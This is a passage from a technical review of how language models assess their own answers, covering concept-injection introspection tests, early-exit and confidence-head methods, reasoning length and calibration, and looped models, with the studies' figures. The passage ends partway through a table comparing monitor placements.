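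The timing supports this. The first word of the response often showed whether the model would report a planted thought. Wrong guesses at the concept came after about 12 words. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words on average when the concept was planted at layer 35. When the researchers planted the concept only during the prompt, detection hardly changed, but the models mentioned the right concept less often if it had been planted in the upper half of the network. The models seem able to detect a planted concept while processing the prompt, but naming it often depends on the concept's continued influence as they write.

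The depth at which models monitored themselves best also varied. Qwen and Llama both detected concepts most often at layer 30, which is about a third of the way up Qwen's 94 layers and a quarter of the way up Llama's 126. In Claude, the best layer was two thirds of the way up.

Some apparent detections may simply reflect a tendency to say yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report a planted thought when asked about another model as when asked about itself. At layer 30 it did distinguish the two cases, but with strong steering it also claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials. It claimed to detect a planted thought more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still think the ability to detect one is real at such layers.

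Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell a change to their activations from an unusual prompt. In some trials they planted a concept in the activations, and in others they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with one. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported a planted thought in both cases. Even when the models could answer that the text had been manipulated instead, they could not reliably distinguish the two.

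This matters for depth because detecting that something is unusual may take far fewer steps than representing what is happening in one's own network. The roughly eight layers between a concept planted at layer 37 and Gemma's main gate may be enough for detection but far too few for representation. Failing to represent what is happening in its network would not show that a model lacks the depth to estimate whether its answer is right, since that estimate needs only one number.

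### Location and cost

Gemma may rate its answers after writing them either because too few layers remain to rate them in the pass that produces them, or because nothing in its training rewarded an earlier rating. Both explanations predict the same pattern of layers and positions, so finding where a trained model assesses itself doesn't show that it has to do so there. Comparing models that differ only in depth could help distinguish the two explanations, as could studying looped models, which run the same layers several times.

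The experiments also did not measure whether self-assessment makes a model's answers worse. In the verbal-confidence study, the answer was already part of the prompt, so changing the newline after it could not affect the answer's quality.

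## What early exits and confidence heads cost in accuracy

Researchers have measured how training a model's layers for a second task affects its answers, though usually not to study self-monitoring. Some train intermediate layers to produce answers too, so the model can stop early and save computation. Others add a confidence head that predicts whether an answer is right. In both cases the network keeps the same number of layers, so researchers can directly compare its accuracy with and without the second task.

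### How a model decides to stop

An early-exit model checks after each layer whether it is sure enough of the next token. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, describe a method known as CALM. After layer i, the model converts its current vector into token probabilities and calculates a confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1. It stops at the first layer where

cᵢ ≥ λ

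and writes the token that ranks first there. If no layer reaches the threshold λ, the model uses its last layer as usual.

One measure of confidence is the gap between the two highest probabilities. Suppose an eight-layer model has to complete "The capital of Australia is", and the gap stays below 0.1 in the first two layers.

| Layer | First candidate | Second candidate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
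| 3 | Sydney, 0.40 | Canberra, 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 4 | Sydney, 0.48 | Canberra, 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 5 | Canberra, 0.55 | Sydney, 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Canberra, 0.80 | Sydney, 0.12 | 0.68 |
| 8 | Canberra, 0.92 | Sydney, 0.04 | 0.88 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the model stops after layer 6 and saves two layers. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 makes it stop after layer 3 and write "Sydney".

An early mistake can degrade all the text after it, so CALM can also start with a stricter threshold and relax it as the text gets longer. In one setting, the threshold falls from 0.82 at the first token to 0.72 at the end.

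Schuster and colleagues also measured confidence by the similarity between successive layers' vectors and, separately, with a linear classifier that predicts whether the current layer's top token matches the final layer's. They trained the classifier after the rest of the network, with all other weights frozen, so that training it could not change the model's answers. The table shows how many of its eight layers the model used on average when its output could differ from the full model's by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

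| Measure of confidence | Summaries | Translation | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the top two tokens | 5.73 | 3.35 | 1.65 |
| Trained classifier | 7.16 | 5.50 | 2.59 |
| Similarity of successive layers | 8.00 | 7.68 | 2.00 |

The gap, a form of first-order confidence, let the model stop sooner than the trained classifier did. But deciding when to stop is easier than self-assessment, because the model only has to predict whether more layers would change the token, not whether the token is right. For example, a model that wrongly favoured "Sydney" in every layer would stop early.

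### Training intermediate layers to answer

A model's output step is designed for vectors from the last layer and works poorly on earlier ones. Early-exit training therefore usually gives every exit its own prediction loss ℓᵢ and minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = ω₁ℓ₁ + ω₂ℓ₂ + … + ω_Lℓ_L

CALM makes each layer's weight proportional to the layer's number. With eight layers, the weights run from 1/36 to 8/36, so the last layer gets only 22% of the total. Schuster and colleagues found that this weighting mostly preserved the accuracy of their small model. With 40 layers, the last layer would get 5%.

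A toy example shows how the losses can conflict. Suppose the last layer and an early exit share a single parameter θ. The last layer does best at θ = 1 and the early exit at θ = 0, and the early exit's loss has weight γ:

total loss = (θ − 1)² + γθ²

The minimum is at θ = 1/(1 + γ).

| Weight γ | Best θ | Last layer's loss | Early exit's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
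| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A weight of 0.1 improves the early exit considerably and barely raises the last layer's loss, because a loss is nearly flat around its minimum. Larger weights raise the last layer's loss much more. The same reasoning applies if the second task is to judge the answer, or if a single reward covers both the answer and the stated confidence. In a real network, the two tasks may also need some of the same features, so training on one can improve the other.

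### When early exits harm the last layer

The conflict first appeared in image recognition. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, added one intermediate classifier to a ResNet, a common type of image network, and gave both classifiers equal weight. The final classifier's accuracy fell by up to 7%, with larger drops when the intermediate classifier was lower in the network. They suggest that the lower layers learned features for the intermediate classifier and discarded information that the upper layers needed.

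A DenseNet, in which each layer connects directly to all later ones, lost much less accuracy. Its upper layers can bypass features that serve only the early answer. A transformer is closer to a ResNet in this respect, since both add each layer's output to a running total instead of keeping the outputs separate.

The order of training matters a great deal. *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues, 2025) compared three training procedures on image and text networks. The table gives the accuracy of a vision transformer on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, when its average computation is limited to a given share of the full network's.

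| Training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network first, then exits with the network frozen | 10.2% | 33.9% | 68.0% | 78.4% |
| Network and exits together from the start | 50.1% | 74.0% | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Network first, then network and exits together | 49.5% | 75.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% |

Freezing the network preserves its accuracy at full computation but leaves the earliest exits almost useless. Training everything together from the start fixes the early exits but lowers accuracy at full computation by 1.9 points. Training the network on its main task first avoids nearly all of that drop without adding layers, so a shortage of layers can explain very little of it.

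The third procedure beat the frozen network at full computation by 1.5 to 6.3 points in four of the six combinations of network and dataset that Kubaty and colleagues tabulate. All four used smaller image datasets. The third procedure also trains the network for longer, which may explain part of the gain.

### Early answers in language models

*Relaxed Recursive Transformers* (2024) reports a similar comparison for language models. It converts an 18-layer Gemma model into a block of nine layers that runs twice, then trains the model to answer after the first run as well. The weights below are relative to the loss on the final answer, and the accuracies are averages over seven tests of language and general knowledge.

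| When the early answer was trained | Weight | After 9 layers | After 18 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | 51.7% |
| During the conversion | 0.1 | 49.2% | 50.2% |
| After it, with the network frozen | – | 35.0% | 51.7% |
| After it | 0.01 | 42.1% | 52.4% |
| After it | 0.1 | 47.1% | 52.5% |
| After it | 0.3 | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| After it | 0.5 | 49.8% | 50.5% |

Training the early answer during the conversion lowered the final answer's accuracy by 1.5 points compared with an equally long conversion without it. The models in the last four rows trained on an additional 15 billion tokens, so the model with a weight of 0.01, whose training hardly involved the early answer, is a fairer baseline for them than 51.7%. Compared with that model, a weight of 0.1 improved the early answer by five points without measurably lowering the final answer's accuracy, while a weight of 0.5 lowered it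 by 1.9 points. The toy example shows the same pattern. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, also concludes from these figures that moderate weights largely preserve the final answer's accuracy.

The drop in accuracy did not always disappear. The researchers also built variants in which the two runs use slightly different parameters, trained them for longer, and then added early answers with a weight of 0.1. The final answers of the two-run Gemma variants lost 1.8 to 2.2 points. An ordinary Gemma model lost 1.3 points after training on the same amount of extra text, so the early answers can account for only part of the drop.

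Results from other work on language models are also mixed. *LayerSkip* (2024) continues training existing models with an early-exit loss while randomly skipping layers. The last layer lost little accuracy in most of these models, but more in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reducing the weights of the exits during training so that the exits do not conflict with the final output.

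By contrast, *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) finds that models that skipped layers at random, often at first and less later on, had the lowest final loss for a given amount of training computation and also had better early exits. A developer with a fixed amount of computation therefore need not choose between low final loss and good early exits. The result doesn't show that early answers by themselves help the last layer, because skipping layers also reduces the computation each training step needs.

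Stopping early can also reduce the accuracy of later tokens. They normally read the upper-layer states of earlier positions, and a model that stops at layer 6 never computes those states for layers 7 and 8. CALM uses copies of the last vector it computed in their place. Bae, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models*, tested this with an ideal rule that stops only when the current top token is the one the last layer would choose. On summaries of conversations, scores on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text, still fell by 0.7 points in a small model and 1.2 in a larger one. On two sets of longer texts, they fell by 8.0 and 4.7 points.

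So the upper layers can matter for later tokens even after the prediction for the current token has stopped changing. A judge that took over those layers would have to preserve the information later tokens use, or the rest of the answer could get worse.

### Newer models stop later

Early exits looked promising partly because older language models seemed to have more layers than they needed. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested whether this is still true of models not trained for early exits. Their rule decided when to stop by comparing each layer's output with the final output, which would not be available in a real early exit. The table shows the largest share of layers each model could skip while losing no more than five points of accuracy.

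| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Continued training seems to be one reason for the decline. In Pythia-12B's published checkpoints, the middle layers became less similar to the final output as training went on. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B also settled on its output at a later layer than the base version did. Larger models were generally better suited to early exits than smaller ones, and dense transformers were better suited than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

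In the exception, gpt-oss-20B, Hu found that 85% of tokens settle in the top quarter of the layers. Wei and colleagues found that the model's overall probability distribution takes shape early, but tokens with similar probabilities keep changing rank. Whether a model seems to finish early can therefore depend on whether one measures the overall distribution or the ranking of tokens.

These results weaken the argument that a large model can spare its upper layers for judging, at least without retraining. They are less informative about when judging could start, because a model may hold an answer well before its output step can use it, as Biran and colleagues found.

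*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that when Mistral 7B's own output step was applied after block 15, about halfway up, it chose the same token as the full model 5.5% of the time. A new output head, trained on only 8,000 tokens, raised this to 30.2%. After block 27, the figures were 33.7% and 49.4%. *Telescopic Language Models* (2026) also finds that retraining the output step alone recovers only part of what a shortened model loses, and that the lower layers have to be trained too.

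### Adding a confidence head to a finished model

A confidence head leaves the answer where it is and adds a second output. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained one for Gemma 2 2B, a model with 26 layers, as follows:

1. The model answered about 88,000 questions, nearly all of them about a passage that contains the answer.
2. A program compared each answer with reference answers and labelled it right or wrong.
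3. For each question and answer, the researchers took the last layer's vector at the final token, a list of 2,304 numbers.
4. They rescaled these numbers to a common range, giving a vector z, and fitted p = σ(w · z + b) to the labels.

Training changes only the head's 2,305 parameters, and no layer of the model takes p as input. The model therefore computes exactly the same token probabilities with or without the head, though a program can use p to withhold an answer.

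Alves and Vermeersch wanted to let a system act on confident answers automatically and send the rest to a person. They compared the head with several alternatives, including classifiers that read only the question, the passage and the answer.

| Source of confidence | AUROC | Share automated at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence head | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.80 | 15.4% |
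| Classifiers that read only the text | 0.80 | 9.0% to 22.7% |
| The model grading its answer in a separate call | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.57 | 0% |

About 810 of every 1,000 answers were right. With the head, the system would automate 621 of the 1,000 and make about 31 mistakes. A person would check the other 379, of which about 160 would be wrong.

The head was badly calibrated at first, with an expected calibration error of 0.22, because it was too cautious. A fixed rescaling reduced this to 0.006 and left the AUROC unchanged. The model's stated confidence had a calibration error of only 0.07 before any rescaling, but it was nearly useless for finding mistakes.

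It is less clear how much of the head's success depends on the model's internal state. The classifiers that read only the text reached 0.80, so the text alone contains much of the information about likely mistakes. The head also did worse on six other, unfamiliar sets of questions, where its average AUROC was 0.82 and it could automate only 20.7% of answers at 95% accuracy, even with a threshold chosen on those same answers. On 164 questions about common misconceptions, the head reached 0.62 and the model's own grading reached 0.66, a difference well within the margin of error.

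This head reads the position of the last answer token after the model has chosen that token and processed it through all 26 layers, so the head leaves every layer available for computing the answer.

### Frozen and joint training compared

*BackPlay* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a head on a frozen network with one whose training also changed the network. Both were tested on a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at a time. Tokens filled in during the same pass can contradict each other, so the head estimates how likely each one is to be right. Every few passes, the system blanks out the tokens with the lowest estimates, and the model fills them in again.

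The model had a billion parameters and 20 blocks, as its layers are called here. In one version, Liu and colleagues froze it and trained only the head. In the other, they trained both together on

loss for filling in blanks + γ × loss for judging tokens

and reported the best result from three values of γ. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Version | Correction off | Correction on |
|---|---|---|
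| Original model, no head | 61.33% | – |
| Head trained on the frozen model | 61.33% | 63.46% |
| Head and model trained together | 60.56% | 62.62% |

Joint training lowered GSM8K accuracy by 0.77 points before any correction. The test has 1,319 problems, so the difference is about ten problems and could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues do not claim that joint training is always harmful.

Joint training did not make correction more useful, at least with this head. Correction added 2.13 points to the frozen model and 2.06 to the jointly trained one. If the frozen network had lacked something the judge needed, joint training could have supplied it, and the gain from correction should have grown.

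The head also adds two transformer layers of its own, which read the output of block 19, so its judgement comes after 21 layers, one more than the model uses to fill in a blank. The condition a + j ≤ L doesn't apply to a head with its own layers. The tokens it judges are already in the input, so the network can process them from the first block on.

A rise in accuracy after correction only partly reflects good judgement, because a second attempt helps even when the tokens are chosen at random. In an 8-billion-parameter model that filled in four tokens per pass, correction raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.2% to 67.5%. Blanking out random tokens instead raised it to 63.1%, so about 60% of the gain did not depend on good judgement. Correction also took more computation, averaging 50 passes per problem instead of 40.

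### From early answers to judgements

Judging would probably lose less accuracy than early exits do, because an early exit requires the lower layers to produce the whole answer in a form ready for output, while a judge has to produce only one number.

The early-exit results are more relevant if a judge needs the upper half of the network, because the recursive Gemma model would then have to answer after nine of its 18 layers. In the best case, its accuracy at that point was 49.8%, compared with about 52.4% after all 18, a loss of 2.6 points. With half the layers, He and colleagues' models for tracking rearranged cups lost far more, almost three quarters of their span. The loss from reserving layers seems to depend on how many sequential steps the answer takes, and the tests used for the Gemma model mostly need few.

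A head trained on a frozen model cannot show whether answering and judging compete, because it cannot reduce the model's accuracy. It can read only what the model already computes. If it misses an error, the model may have too few layers to compute the missing information, or training may never have rewarded the model for computing it. Training made a large difference for early answers, where the same nine layers reached 35.0% when frozen and up to 49.8% when training could change them. BackPlay found no comparable gain for judging, but it made only one comparison, on one small model. Repeating that comparison with 10, 20 and 40 blocks would show whether the small loss from joint training depends on depth.

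## Whether more reasoning or repeated layers improve self-assessment

If a model judges its answers badly because it has too few sequential steps, giving it more should help. It can get more by writing longer reasoning, since each new token starts another forward pass, or by running the same layers several times per token. Researchers have measured calibration in both cases, but rarely to test whether depth is the bottleneck.

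### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. Every model had to reason about the question, then about its confidence, and then choose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set, the reasoning model had a better expected calibration error (ECE), AUROC and Brier score than its counterpart.

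Two of the question sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, ask for facts, and written reasoning barely improves answers to such questions, so a gain in self-assessment there is unlikely to be a by-product of better answers. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right less often than the ordinary GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but its AUROC was higher (0.72 against 0.64). *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the stated confidence of reasoning models correlates more strongly with being right than that of ordinary models, and that it is finer-grained. Multiples of five per cent made up 61% of the reasoning models' estimates, compared with 91% for ordinary models.

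The count of 33 may be slightly wrong. Yoon and colleagues' results for Qwen3 in thinking mode match their results for QwQ, a different model, to three decimal places on every measure, so one set was probably copied by mistake. This is unfortunate because Qwen3 can run with or without thinking on the same weights.

In another experiment that also kept the weights fixed, the researchers showed three ordinary models three examples of a reasoning model thinking slowly (trying alternatives, checking and backtracking). The table gives their TriviaQA results without and with these examples.

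| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.9% → 70.9% | 0.135 → 0.091 | 0.714 → 0.784 |
| GLM-4-32B | 78.3% → 80.0% | 0.150 → 0.029 | 0.631 → 0.796 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 72.8% → 70.8% | 0.118 → 0.096 | 0.712 → 0.798 |

The models became much better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with the same layers and nearly the same accuracy. This is good evidence that a single pass was not using everything the model knew about its answers. It is weaker evidence about the number of steps, because the ordinary models had also written reasoning before they saw the examples, and the examples changed the kind of reasoning as well as the amount.

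### What in the reasoning helps

To see how self-assessment changes during reasoning, Yoon and colleagues cut off each chain of thought at 10% intervals, starting from 0%, and made the model answer and state its confidence each time. In the reasoning models, nearly every measure of self-assessment improved steadily as the chain went on, while accuracy changed little. The ordinary models mostly showed no trend, and some got worse at assessing themselves.

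In one example, the reasoning model gave the answer "Cleisthenes" wherever the researchers interrupted it, but its confidence kept changing as it generated more tokens. Its confidence rose when it recalled another fact that fitted, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again after it rejected him.

The researchers also removed parts of the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked it again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

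| Reasoning available to the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Most of the benefit came from reasoning about the question, and explicit reasoning about confidence made little difference. Removing the hedging phrases made the model overconfident but improved discrimination, because the model then rated its confidence in almost every answer at either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were usually right.

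Without the alternatives and backtracking, the model was as badly calibrated as with no reasoning. But it kept about half of the gain in AUROC, and more than four fifths of it on NonambigQA. Straightforward reasoning therefore supplied much of the information about which answers were wrong, while considering alternatives mainly kept the model from being overconfident. The edits also shortened the text, which could explain some of the loss.

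### A longer budget and more overconfidence

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which labels many of its findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and asked models to predict them, varying Gemini 2.5 Flash's limit on thinking tokens from zero to 24,576.

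Accuracy rose from 41.7% without thinking to 45.0% with a 192-token thinking budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. With only 300 statements, the early gain could easily be chance. Meanwhile, the model chose labels that were too high more and more often, and by the researchers' measure its overconfidence grew from 6% with no thinking to 21.3% at 384 tokens. On a second task, predicting how sure a cancer research agency is that various substances cause cancer, overconfidence grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

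### Why the results differ

The two studies use different standards for the right level of confidence. If experts gave a statement medium confidence and Gemini chooses "high", Lacombe and colleagues count this as overconfidence by one level. But Gemini might be only 40% sure that "high" is the right label. Yoon and colleagues asked their models for this kind of self-assessment and compared it with whether the answer was right. Because Lacombe and colleagues didn't ask for one, their result shows that longer thinking made the model overrate the evidence for scientific claims, but not whether it became a worse judge of its own answers.

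The right standard for a model's confidence can change while the model is thinking. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before thinking is about whether the model can solve the question, while confidence stated afterwards is about one particular answer. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, it should state 75% confidence beforehand. Afterwards, its confidence should ideally be close to 100% if its solution is right and close to 0% if it is wrong.

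The type of task matters as well. An expert's confidence in a climate finding depends on which studies exist, and no amount of thinking can supply studies the model doesn't know. When Lacombe and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web, its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. (The IPCC prints its confidence labels next to the statements, so the search may simply have found them.)

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a related difference between recall and reasoning. They trained probes to predict two large reasoning models' final answers from activations partway through the chain of thought. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer near the start, and stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens at similar accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged gradually, and stopping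 early saved only 30%. So extra reasoning contributes less when the model either remembers a fact or doesn't. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Yoon and colleagues found improvements on factual questions too.

Longer reasoning may also make a model more confident in its first guess, whether or not that guess is right. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) describes this with a simple model of reasoning in which the language model begins with a hypothesis, every later token depends on it, and confidence grows with the amount of text that agrees with it. Suppose 60% of first guesses are right, and the language model's stated confidence is 70% after a short chain and 90% after a long one. Accuracy stays at 60%, so overconfidence grows from 10 percentage points to 30. Confidence rises equally for right and wrong guesses, so discrimination doesn't improve.

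The paper's data support this poorly. On 47 trick questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.104 with a budget of about 128 tokens to 0.015 with about 2,048. The paper also reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every budget. These results can't both be true, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it would have to be above 0.25 at every budget.

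The editing experiment by Yoon and colleagues is better evidence for the idea. When they left only the reasoning that supported the final answer, ECE almost quadrupled without loss of accuracy. One-sided reasoning seems to raise confidence whether or not it is warranted, and reasoning that includes a search for alternatives counteracts this. A longer chain could contain more of either kind.

That would explain why simply demanding more reasoning has no consistent effect. Yoon and colleagues appended "Wait" to finished chains of thought to make the models continue, but this did not reliably improve calibration. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for numerical estimates with ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. More reasoning effort did not significantly improve the thinking models' estimates overall, and where it did affect individual models, it helped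 in some cases and hurt in others. At every level of effort, the ranges contained the true value at most 44% of the time.

### Running the same layers again

A looped model gets its extra steps without writing anything. Ouro-2.6B, an open model with 2.6 billion parameters, has 48 layers and runs them four times for each token, so its longest chain in one pass is 192 layers. If a model runs L layers R times, the condition for fitting an answer and its assessment into one pass becomes

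a + j ≤ R × L

Looping could also help when the layers that check a result come before the layers that compute it. Bertolazzi and colleagues found this order in small models, which checked a sum before computing it. In a looped model, the top layer's output returns to the bottom layer on every loop, so the checking layers can run again with the sum available.

Some looped models can also decide how many loops to use. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, describes an exit gate that reads the last layer's vector after each loop t and gives a probability λₜ of stopping there. The probability of stopping for the first time at loop t is

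pₜ = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁)

and the last loop gets whatever probability remains. The model stops at the first loop where the running total reaches a threshold q. For example:

| Loop | Gate's output λₜ | Probability of stopping here | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 4 | – | 0.09 | 1.00 |

With q = 0.5 the model stops after two loops, and with q = 0.9 after three.

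The gate is a small monitor inside the model, but like an early-exit rule, it decides only when to stop. *Looped Transformers* warns that neither high confidence nor a stable internal state guarantees a correct prediction. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, found that a simpler rule, using confidence read directly from the intermediate predictions, often worked as well as a trained gate or better, including in Ouro.

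### Calibration from loop to loop

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, October 2026) measured accuracy and calibration after every loop in eight models. The researchers ran Ouro for six loops, although its developers had trained it with four. The table gives averages over five sets of prompts.

| Model | Accuracy after first loop | Best accuracy | Accuracy after last loop | ECE, first → last loop |
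|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 53.4% | 60.5% | 58.0% | 0.181 → 0.087 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 56.1% | 60.4% | 60.2% | 0.164 → 0.080 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 48.4% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 0.132 → 0.181 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 47.6% | 48.6% | 45.2% | 0.136 → 0.213 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | 24.0% | 42.1% | 42.0% | 0.375 → 0.096 |
| Huginn (3.5B) | 45.4% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 0.117 → 0.079 |
| Parcae-1.3B | 36.8% | 40.4% | 40.2% | 0.054 → 0.060 |
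| Rec-OLMo | 43.7% | 45.5% | 45.3% | 0.086 → 0.083 |

The base Ouro models did best after three or four loops, and two further loops, which they weren't trained for, made them worse. In Parcae and Rec-OLMo, calibration hardly changed. The base and Thinking versions of Ouro give the most informative comparison because they have the same layers and ran the same number of loops. Looping halved the calibration error of the base models but raised that of the Thinking models, which were trained to reason, so extra depth can help or harm depending on the training.

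However, these figures measure something narrower than self-assessment. The researchers tested how well each loop predicted the next token of the prompt and used the top token's probability as the confidence, which is a first-order measure. Training a model to write out reasoning does little to keep it good at predicting other people's questions. ECE also can't show whether the models became better at identifying their errors.

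The study does show how much room a judge might have. In the Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo models, between 76% and 89% of the tokens in an answer settled in the first loop. In Ouro-2.6B as trained, that leaves three loops, or 144 layers. But the later loops mostly widened the lead of the token already chosen, and they did not change more tokens on difficult mathematics problems than on easy ones. (Most of these tokens were presumably routine ones, as in ordinary transformers, so the figures may overstate the room left after a difficult result.)

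Stability is also a poor sign that an answer is correct. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, tracked Huginn's answers to 128 multiple-choice questions from MMLU over 32 loops. Over the last 28 loops, 24 answers changed from wrong to right, seven from right to wrong, and 30 from one wrong answer to another. From loop 16 onwards, only four changed from wrong to right, and six from right to wrong. Of the 108 answers that were the same after loop 16 and at the end, 68 were wrong.

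### Reading correctness before the answer

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) looked for information about correctness inside Ouro-RLTT, a version of Ouro-2.6B with further reinforcement learning. The model received a few facts and rules and had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin trained a probe on activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

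Much of the probe's performance could come from recognising hard questions. On a second set of 1,164 questions, the probe alone scored 0.683, while token probabilities combined with facts about the question, such as proof length, scored 0.681. Adding the probe to these other predictors raised the score to 0.734, but the uncertainty interval for that gain included zero.

Kirin therefore also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which removes differences in difficulty. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs. A simple classifier that read only the 48 written tokens did equally well, so this is not clear evidence of private knowledge inside the network. On this set, the probe seems mainly to have detected signs that the model was about to commit early to a wrong answer. It chose correctly in 76% of pairs where the wrong answer came first and in 52%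 of the others. On school mathematics, the same comparison was inconclusive.

Kirin tested whether looping makes such information easier to read by training other probes to pick the best of several finished answers, where guessing would succeed 28% of the time. At layer 8, the probes succeeded 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third. Some of the improvement on the second loop may have come from the upper half of the first loop rather than from repetition, and any 48-layer transformer would have those layers too. The probes on the first loop went no higher than layer 24, so the results don't rule this out. The answers also came from public datasets, so the probes were judging work by people and other models.

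### Extra steps and the training to use them

Although the probe succeeded, Kirin found no evidence that Ouro itself uses the information. Pushing the activations in directions derived from the probes did not consistently improve the answers. Extra loops did help. Given two attempts per question, the model solved 38% of a set of logic questions with one loop and 84% with two loops. But giving more loops to the questions that a probe or the exit gate marked as hard worked no better than distributing the same number of loops at random. Kirin's best guess is that training never connected these internal signals to the outcome.

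Checking is not always useful in written reasoning either. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models. Training models to think made them correct themselves and voice uncertainty more often, but other habits were more closely associated with right answers. Well-calibrated confidence was one of the strongest signs of a right answer, while admissions of uncertainty were often unrelated to correctness or associated with wrong answers.

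More steps therefore seem to give a model the opportunity to check its answer, which it could do by testing an alternative or using the same checking layers again. It still has to learn from training which checks to make and how far to trust them. This is consistent with the earlier experiment by Damani and colleagues, in which calibration improved mostly because of the reward.

Looped models would allow a cleaner test than written reasoning, because researchers can change the number of steps without changing the weights or the text. They could train a looped model with a reward for accurate confidence, run it with one, two and four loops, and measure how well its confidence separates right from wrong answers to the same question. If limited depth is holding back self-assessment, this within-question AUROC should rise with each loop, even for answers that don't change after the first.

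## Where to place a monitor in a model

Developers who want a model to flag its own errors must choose where in the computation to read its judgement. This choice determines what information the monitor can use, how many serial steps it has and how long users wait.

### The cost of five placements

Take a model with 60 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers that writes a 200-token answer at 50 tokens a second. The answer takes 4 seconds, and each forward pass takes 0.02 seconds. A developer could add one of these monitors:

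- A head on middle layers reads the vector after layer 30 each time the model produces a token.
- A head just after the answer reads a newline that the system adds once the answer is complete.
- For a written confidence report, the system adds a 20-token request and the model replies with one token, such as "80".
- For a reasoned check, the system adds the same request and the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning before its one-token verdict.
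- A separate reader, here a retrained copy of the model on its own hardware, receives the vectors from layer 40 at all 200 positions of the answer.

The table counts layers from the latest token of the answer and compares the extra arithmetic with that of writing the answer.

| Monitor | Longest chain of layers | Extra tokens | Extra arithmetic | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head on middle layers | 30 | 0 | under 0.001% | almost none |
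| Head just after the answer | 60 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.02 s |
| Written confidence report | 60 | 21 | 10% | 0.02 s |
| Reasoned check | 18,060 | 321 | 160% | 6 s |
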